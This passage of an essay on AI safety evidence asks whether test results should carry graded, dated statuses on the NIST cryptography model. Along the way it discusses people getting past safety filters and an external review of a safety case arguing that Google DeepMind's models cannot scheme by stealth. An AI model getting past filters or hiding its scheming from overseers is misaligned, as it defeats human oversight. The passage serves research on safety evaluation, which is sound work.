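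In another invented example, a developer argues that a model is safe as long as it solves fewer than 25% of 200 hacking problems. The model solves 40, or 20%. An audit then finds that 50 of the problems it failed have faulty tests. On the other 150 problems, its score is 26.7%, over the limit. If the developer kept the transcripts, it can have the 50 rejected answers checked by hand and give the corrected result a status of its own. If it didn't keep them, the old result is disallowed, because all 50 answers might have been right, which would make the score 45%.

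*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for withdrawing faulty benchmarks. It defines deprecation as avoiding a benchmark for current and future models, which is closer to NIST's "disallowed" than to its "deprecated". A full deprecation withdraws the whole benchmark, while a partial one keeps the sound parts and corrects or removes the rest. Errors can be concentrated in the parts that matter most for safety. The paper cites a review of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, that found errors in 6.49% of questions overall but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

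The proposal also has something like legacy use. The notice should explain how to interpret past results and allow authorised use of the old benchmark for research, archiving and legal investigations. The proposal includes a timetable, suggested replacements and a right of appeal. Outside bodies could issue notices when a benchmark's developers are absent or unwilling, and the EU's AI Office could keep a list for safety tests. An outside list would be useful because a developer whose model scores low on a dangerous-capability test has little reason to look for errors that would raise the score.

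Epoch AI's "Flawed" label would need a stated purpose, a date and a person who must accept the risk before it could serve as a "deprecated" status.

Legacy use only partly fits a flawed test, because the test was faulty from the start, while the signature on the 2009 contract was sound when the supplier made it and weakened later. An auditor may still consult the test result to judge whether the developer acted reasonably on what it knew. But the result was never good evidence of whether the model was safe at the time, and proof that nobody altered the record doesn't change that. A change of status also does not depend on the result's age. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the general point that evidence needs to be fresh but that recent data can still be invalid.

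### A result from a predecessor model

Developers often have good evidence about an older model and little about its successor. In SP 800-131A, one algorithm's status never carries over to another. For example, AES did not get its approval from Triple DES. By the same logic, a result from the older model would be disallowed as evidence about the new one until the developer showed that it still applied.

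Current practice can be more lenient. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on alert thresholds set below the dangerous level. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. This gives the old result acceptable status for new models, which is justified only if models improve between tests by less than the gap between the two levels.

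*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well audit results carry over, though for bias and not for dangerous abilities. Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months. Of the four models he tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same route. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The successors of the other models had the same preference to different degrees, and one applied it when deciding whether to invest instead of how much.

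The direction of the bias therefore carried over from old models to new, but its size did not. Safety arguments often depend on the size, because they use numerical limits such as 8 hours. Ability also tends to grow from one model to the next, so a predecessor's success at a dangerous task is good evidence that its successor can do it, while its failure is weak evidence that the successor can't. The predecessor's result could be acceptable as a reason for caution and disallowed as a reason for release.

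Fixed dates fit this case badly because the provider may replace the model at any time, and the evidence then loses its standing. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed the promised period in both cases he could check. He recommends tying new audits to model changes and identifying the model version in every response. A deployer that buys access to a model would need both measures to know that a status had changed.

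A short comparison can justify giving an old result deprecated status for a successor model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* proposes a "sentinel bridge", a small set of cases chosen in advance and run on the new model. The cases should be the ones most likely to change the conclusion, such as tasks just beyond the old model's reach. If the new model also fails them, the developer has a reason to keep using the old result, at a recorded risk, until it completes a full test. Of the 40 studies the paper audited, 35 included a model family that already had a successor when the study appeared, but only three had clearly repeated any tests on a successor.

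Comparing each model with its predecessor can also miss slow growth. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a standard pattern for claiming that a new version is as safe as the previous one. Suppose a developer starts with the invented model that can complete 2-hour tasks, and accepts any successor whose task length is at most 10% longer than its predecessor's. The fifteenth successor could complete 8.4-hour tasks, which is over the limit, even though every model passed its comparison. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that had a full test.

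### An argument that rests on a safeguard

When an argument relies on a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the margin is the effort it takes to get past the safeguard.

Suppose skilled testers need 40 hours to obtain a dangerous answer, and the developer considers 10 hours the minimum (both figures are invented). That is again a margin of two doublings, and the developer could calculate dates from it as before, but attacks on filters may not improve steadily. Once somebody posts a way through online, the next person may need only minutes. The status could go from acceptable to disallowed in a day, so the developer would do better to watch for new attacks continuously than to rely on a date.

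Safeguards also have an advantage over cryptographic algorithms in that developers can repair them. If a developer updates the filter and the testers again need 40 hours, the new result can be acceptable. NIST's statuses usually move towards disallowed, so a scheme for safeguards needs a clear way to restore acceptable status. The old result should remain on record with its status at each date, so that an auditor can tell the filter was vulnerable for a week.

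A safeguard result applies only where the safeguard is present. It would be disallowed for deciding whether to publish the weights or for judging what a thief could do with them, because whoever runs the model could leave out the safeguard.

The test report must also separate the filter's effect from the model's own limits. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that testing a system only with its safeguards, or only without them, can mislead, and that companies rarely test both versions. If a developer tests only the filtered model and it gives no dangerous answers, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the filter blocked it. If the model seemed to lack the knowledge, the status depends on how well testers tried to elicit it. If the filter blocked the answers, the status depends on how well the filter withstands attacks.

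With both results, the developer can use the deprecated period to plan. In the worked example, the developer has from month 6 to month 12 to build and test a filter, so that the argument can rely on the filter once the evidence of inability is disallowed.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends different audit frequencies for different subjects, and says audits of whole systems and of governance give more durable coverage than audits of models. That is plausible for an organisation's procedures, such as rules on who may switch off a filter, but it does not extend how long a single test result for the filter stays valid.

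### Arguments that combine several results

A safety case usually relies on several results with different statuses. If the conclusion needs all of them, it should have the lowest of their statuses, just as a digital signature is only as strong as the weaker of its key and hash function. Gilda and Gilda recommend the same weakest-link rule for evaluation scores that depend on one another. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average is a respectable 0.79, although the model often gets its facts wrong.

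If either of two results is enough to support a conclusion, the conclusion can take the higher of their statuses, just as a hybrid of two algorithms stays secure while one of them does. This holds only if the two can't fail together. A model's inability to write malicious code and a filter that blocks requests for such code are fairly independent, but one trick may defeat two filters built on the same language model.

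A status also does not show how probable a conclusion is, so two results rated acceptable could leave very different amounts of doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that estimates confidence in the claims that rest directly on evidence and then examines the remaining doubts.

Statuses also do not cover the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Google DeepMind's case on scheming assumed that a model would need both expert human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, so showing that it lacked either would be enough. The external reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, because one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. If they are right, DeepMind's test results could all be rated acceptable and the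 conclusion would still not follow.

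## Graded or binary status for AI safety evidence: the arguments

Four statuses would cost developers, auditors and regulators a good deal of work, and a likeness to NIST's tables is no reason to take that work on. The argument for them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence about the safety of an AI system loses its support gradually.
2. People can forecast part of that loss.
3. Anyone who relies on the evidence needs notice, because replacing it takes time.
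4. Evidence that is too old for new decisions is still useful for auditing past ones.
5. Several statuses with dates therefore serve these people better than a plain "valid" or "invalid".

The premises are not equally strong, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them.

### Gradual loss and sudden failure

Some evidence fails all at once, for example when someone posts online a way to bypass a filter, and an intermediate status would not apply to such evidence.

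Other evidence hardly weakens over time. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which collect the trials of a treatment and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews published in 2010 in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of such reviews. By June 2017, reviewers had updated 293 of them, including 204 with a meta-analysis of the main outcome. In 111 of the 204, the update added no new trials to that analysis. Only 8 of the 204 updates changed the conclusion. Marking all 204 reviews as deprecated after a few years would have cast doubt on 196 conclusions that the updates left unchanged.

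But a conclusion can survive while its support weakens. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the effect on risk. If P is the confidence that a safety argument is correct, then

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 if a safety argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong (both figures are invented). At 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. At 90%, it is about 1 in 1,000. Most people would still believe the argument at 90%, so a binary status would stay "valid" even though the risk had doubled.

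How far this applies depends on the claim. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* suggests that claims about what AI can or cannot do are highly sensitive to a major new model, whereas findings about trust or about how institutions adopt AI often age more slowly. Evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous is one of the sensitive kinds, but it can still weaken gradually if it has a measurable margin, as the invented 2-hour result does.

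Even then, people may be bad at recognising the middle of the scale. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* tested a four-grade scale in medicine. Assessors judged 85 of 127 conclusions still valid, 27 possibly out of date, 7 probably out of date and 8 out of date. When later compared with updated reviews, the grades matched well for 83 of the 85 "still valid" conclusions but for only 11 of the 27 "possibly out of date" ones. A middle grade may therefore reflect the assessor's uncertainty more than the state of the evidence. It is still a fair reason to ask for a closer look, which is all that "deprecated" requires.

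### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

The best measurement of how evidence ages also comes from medicine. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), by Kaveh Shojania and colleagues, applied survival analysis to 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Researchers use this method to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. A review counted as needing an update if, for example, new trials changed a main result from statistically significant to not significant or changed the size of an effect by at least half, or if important new information about harm appeared.

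A signal appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews. The median review went 5.5 years without one (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). A review date based on that median would be too late for the 23 reviews that had a signal within two years, including 15 within one year and 7 on the day they were published.

A constant risk of about 12% a year would give the same median and would produce signals for about 22 reviews in the first two years, close to the 23 observed. The signals may therefore have arrived roughly at random, in which case a review's age would not help predict when it would get a signal. An editor who wanted no more than 10% of reviews to be out of date would have had to set every review to expire within a year, although half stayed sound for more than five years.

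The result also depends on what counts as ageing. Shojania and colleagues found signals of ageing in more than half their reviews, while the Cochrane study found changed conclusions in about 4%. The studies used different samples, but they also used different tests, and an effect can shrink by half without reversing the conclusion.

AI safety evidence appears to have no equivalent study. The nearest substitute is the trend in what models can do, and estimates of that trend have changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80% of the time, counting length as the time an expert would need. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some such tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's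 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates that estimate to November 2025 and gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

Suppose that on 1 November 2025 the best models were two doublings short of a dangerous level. At eight months per doubling, they would reach it on 1 March 2027. At 4.7 months, they would reach it in mid-August 2026. If the evidence is deprecated when one doubling is left, the shorter estimate moves that date from July to late March 2026. AISI published the shorter estimate in May, so anyone planning with the public estimate would have learned of the change more than a month after the evidence should have been deprecated.

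AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which looked stable, but the next two models broke the trend. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI was also running out of sufficiently hard tasks, because Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

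Defenders of dated statuses can reply that the forecast was wrong about the speed but right about the direction. METR's separate data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Someone who used either short estimate would at least have known that the evidence would not last through 2026, which they could not have learned from a plain "valid".

The direction of the error matters, though. Factoring advanced more slowly than expected, so NIST could give users of 1024-bit RSA more time. AISI's revision went the other way, and that kind of error leaves people relying on evidence that has already lapsed. Forecasts can therefore be used to set a latest date for reviewing a result, but not to promise that the result will last until then.

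### Notice when models change every two months

NIST gave owners of Triple DES systems almost five years' notice of the final date. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) puts the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so a five-year warning would span about 30 releases.

Published evidence is often old before a warning period could begin. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* audited 40 studies and found that the newest model in each had a median age of 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, and the newest model in it was about 287 days old.

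A model can also change without a release. AISI received a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. It solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Evidence from the earlier checkpoint became out of date without any public announcement.

These facts rule out a notice period of years, but people still need some notice. The length of the notice should depend on how long the evidence takes to replace, regardless of how often the models change. A developer can repeat an automated test in days. The laboratory trial with novices took almost eight months from start to publication, so a developer who needed a new trial would want at least that much notice, plus time to plan it and recruit participants.

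Replacing evidence may take longer than the evidence lasts. If a trial's result is good for six months and the next trial takes eight, no notice period can prevent a gap in the evidence. The developer then has to start the next trial before the first one has a result, use a quicker test in the meantime, or build an argument that doesn't depend on trials. *The AI Evaluability Gap* makes the related point that re-certification has to keep pace with the decay of a system's evidence.

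The developer's customers also need notice. A hospital with a yearly budget or a bank halfway through a contract cannot work faster just because a new model has come out. Three months' warning would help them, even if it would be of little use to a manufacturer of card readers.

### Old evidence in audits

Auditors need old evidence, but they may not need a special status for it. The owner of an encrypted file cannot read it if a cryptographic module blocks decryption, but calling a safety test "invalid" doesn't stop anyone from reading the report. A rule that developers must keep their records would help an auditor as much as a "legacy use" status would.

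Many records would be too vague for the auditor anyway. Only 7 of the 40 studies in the audit identified the tested model precisely, for example by its version date. The others used names such as ChatGPT or GPT-4o, which left some doubt about which system was tested. After an accident in 2028, nobody could be sure that such a result applied to the model involved. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, asks evaluators to say how they track versions and changes. This information would help an auditor more than a new label would.

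Labels could still help auditors by marking results that were once sound as "expired" and results of a faulty test as "refuted". The label "legacy use" does not make this distinction.

### A plain verdict with an end date

Together, the premises mainly support giving results expiry dates. A regulator could announce in January that a result is "valid until 30 June", which is a binary status that gives five months' notice. NIST's 2024 draft treats short HMAC keys in much the same way.

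The "deprecated" status adds a period in which somebody must examine a known weakness before relying on the evidence. The case for a graded scheme therefore depends on whether that examination is worth doing, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

One argument for a binary status is that a developer either releases a model or doesn't. Safety cases usually end in a binary claim for the same reason. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, gives the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". However, a yes-or-no decision can rest on graded parts. Aircraft software is graded from A to E, and the regulator still either approves the aircraft or refuses it. Developers also have options in between full release and no release. Srivastava separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision, and allows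 for restricting a system or repairing it first.

The point about bargaining is harder to answer. With one threshold, a developer and a regulator can argue only about whether the evidence meets it. With two, a developer that fails to get "acceptable" can settle for "deprecated" and still release the model, and a regulator under pressure can easily offer that as a compromise.

However, a regulator that must either call evidence "valid" or stop a product may hesitate to stop it. NIST took years to act against Dual_EC_DRBG, and might have taken a milder step sooner. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger for AI evidence. Setting the thresholds before the test would limit bargaining under either scheme.

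People can also use a middle grade to put off replacing evidence, though delay has other causes too. The remedy, as with algorithms, is for anyone who marks evidence as deprecated to also publish the date on which it becomes disallowed.

### Who could accept the risk?

Under SP 800-131A, the data owner decides whether to accept the risk of using a deprecated algorithm. AI safety evidence has no data owner to make that decision, and a developer that accepted the risk of relying on deprecated evidence would be judging its own tests.

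An outsider would be a better judge but may not have the documents. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lacked the documents that would normally support such a case, including those that identify hazards and quantify risks, because Google DeepMind had not published any. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that companies will keep verifiers out if the verifiers protect trade secrets too little, but can withhold information or suppress findings if the protection is too strong, and no tested balance exists yet.

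Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. That would improve the examination but would not give the outsiders the right to accept a risk for the public.

Whether AI safety evidence should have graded or binary statuses probably has to depend on who is exposed to the risk. A software company that runs a coding agent only on its own test systems can accept deprecated evidence about the agent, since its own work is at stake. It cannot accept the risk on behalf of customers whose records the agent might leak. For a danger to the public, such as help with biological weapons, acceptance by a named executive would not be enough, even with published reasons. Evidence about such a danger should go straight from acceptable to disallowed unless a public authority has the power to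 accept the risk.

This is a large concession to the binary side, because a middle status is then hardest to justify for the most serious dangers, which attract most of the interest in safety evidence.

### A middle status without a date

Scientific journals already have a status between valid and withdrawn. Editors can publish an "expression of concern" when they seriously doubt a paper but don't have enough evidence to retract it, or when they are waiting for a university to finish an investigation. The paper stays available, and the notice warns readers of a possible problem.

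Editors can issue an expression of concern while the facts are in dispute, which is a clear advantage over NIST's statuses. Evaluators could use something similar when they suspect, but have not proved, that a benchmark has leaked into training data.

The weakness of such a notice is that it normally has no end date. If an investigation stalls, the notice can remain for years, and readers must decide for themselves whether to use the paper. The notice also doesn't name anyone who must accept the risk. An AI version could carry a deadline by which the evaluators must either clear the result or withdraw it. Without a deadline, an "in doubt" status could become permanent, just as a benchmark can stay marked "flawed" on a public page while people keep quoting its scores.

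### Confidence as a number

Assessors could publish a probability that the safety claim is true instead of assigning one of two or four statuses. The probability might be 93% in January and 88% in June, and there would be no boundaries between statuses to dispute.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a safety case about hacking. The part had only seven components, but to be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor had to be about 99.3% confident in each, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They thought it would be very hard to reach such confidence in judgements about the future. To make the estimates reproducible, they had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way to combine expert opinions.

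In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which also appeared as a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence and found examples where nine gave implausible results. For two others, the original papers gave no worked example to reproduce. For the last, Graydon and Holloway could reproduce the calculations but could not build a fair counterexample from them.

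One of Graydon and Holloway's examples concerns a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence showed that engineers had dealt with all of them, the technique gave the claim "the system is safe" a score of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard strongly negative, but the score fell only to 0.765 because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what was known about it had changed.

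They also pointed out that few of the techniques include guidance on what to do with the result. If a calculation gives 80%, the reader doesn't know whether that is ample or far too little. The four statuses are clearer because each is defined by what it permits.

Some of their evidence also counts against grades. In one experiment they discuss, 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. Four statuses assigned by judgement alone could be just as unstable, so assessors would need written rules.

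Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of the criticism but argue that their method avoids it. They first check an argument's logic and look for doubts, and they calculate a probability only if the argument passes. Under this method, the negative evidence about one hazard would have stopped the assessment before anyone calculated a score. When they do calculate a probability, it depends on how the claims fit together, which they illustrate with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

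| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they depend on one another | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are needed and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before (89% for the second given the first, 95% for the third given both) | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
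| Each covers a separate and equal part of the question | Average of the three | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The same three figures can therefore support a confidence of 55% or 99.7%, so a published number means little without the argument behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the top two formulas for general use, because their results keep falling as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues used these two formulas, so their requirement of 99.3% may be too strict.

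Bloomfield and Rushby think it is right to multiply confidences in one case, a claim examined by Barrett and colleagues that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence), revise the safety case within five days (81%) and take the system offline within one more day (56%). Each step depends on the one before, so the confidence in the whole claim is about 22%. This matters for any scheme with dates, because a disallowed status protects nobody if the developer cannot withdraw the model in time.

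### Keeping a list of doubts

Another alternative to grading evidence is to record what is wrong with it. Bloomfield and Rushby set out this approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen ordinary safety cases work poorly for systems that use machine learning. Assessors search for "defeaters", specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true, and must answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt whose risk is negligible.

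Bloomfield and Rushby sort the accepted doubts into grades of their own:

- A significant doubt is above the threshold of concern by itself, so the developer has to remove or reduce it.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. If software that checks code leaves warnings for people to review, 10 might be tolerable but not 100.
- Minor doubts are manageable as a class if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
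- Negligible doubts stay below it even when there are many of them.

Such a list is more useful than the word "deprecated" to the person who has to accept a risk. If the list records that the testers never fine-tuned the model, the reader knows the weakness and which test would remove it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence, and the same objection applies to a one-word status.

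But the method's standard is that an argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment, and AI evidence can hardly meet it for long. For a claim that a model cannot do something, every better prompting technique is credible new information. The developer would have to bring back a date, either by limiting the claim to a stated period or by listing future elicitation as a doubt and saying when it becomes significant.

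A list of doubts also takes time and skill to read, whereas a buyer can look up a status in a minute. The two would work well together if each deprecated result were published with the doubts that led to its status.

### Who would assign the statuses, and when

No body has NIST's role for AI safety evidence, and medicine's experience suggests that a new one would start with a backlog. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that looked for new evidence and gave each review a priority for updating. Between June 2011 and November 2012 it assessed 24 reviews. By then, 11 to 62 months had passed since the last full search for trials, partly because a backlog had built up before the programme began. If an AI body were 11 months behind, the models whose evidence it graded would already have several successors.

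A deeper problem with a central table of trusted tests is that it could encourage developers to comply without thinking, and it could quickly go out of date. Graydon and Holloway recount that in the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety found both problems with detailed official rules, which took so long to make that they were often out of date before or soon after they took effect. Britain responded by making operators responsible for showing that their own systems were safe, which is where the modern safety case comes from.

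It would be better for a public body to publish the conditions under which a status changes, and for independent verifiers to apply them to individual results. The verifiers would need checking too, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* leaves open how often they should update their methods and how an overseer could tell that one was falling behind.

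The conditions should be easy to check, like the written criteria in Shojania's (2007) survival analysis. There, one signal for updating a review could come from a "pivotal" trial, defined as one that was at least three times as large as the biggest earlier trial or appeared in one of five leading medical journals. Anyone can check either condition in minutes without judging the trial's quality.

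*Evaluation Cards* lists events that could prompt a change of status for AI evidence, including saturation, contamination and a change to the model or system. It asks evaluators to say in advance what would make them reconsider a test, but sets no numerical limits. A public body might start with a rule that deprecates a result when an audit finds faults in 10% of the test's questions, or when better elicitation raises the score by half. These figures would be arbitrary at first, as the factor of three for medical trials was, but developers would know them before they saw their results.

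The body would also have to decide what status a result has while people dispute a trigger. Under aviation's rule, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* favours, the result would become deprecated on the day the trigger occurred, and the developer could regain the old status by showing that the event did not affect its claim. The developer would therefore gain nothing by prolonging the dispute.
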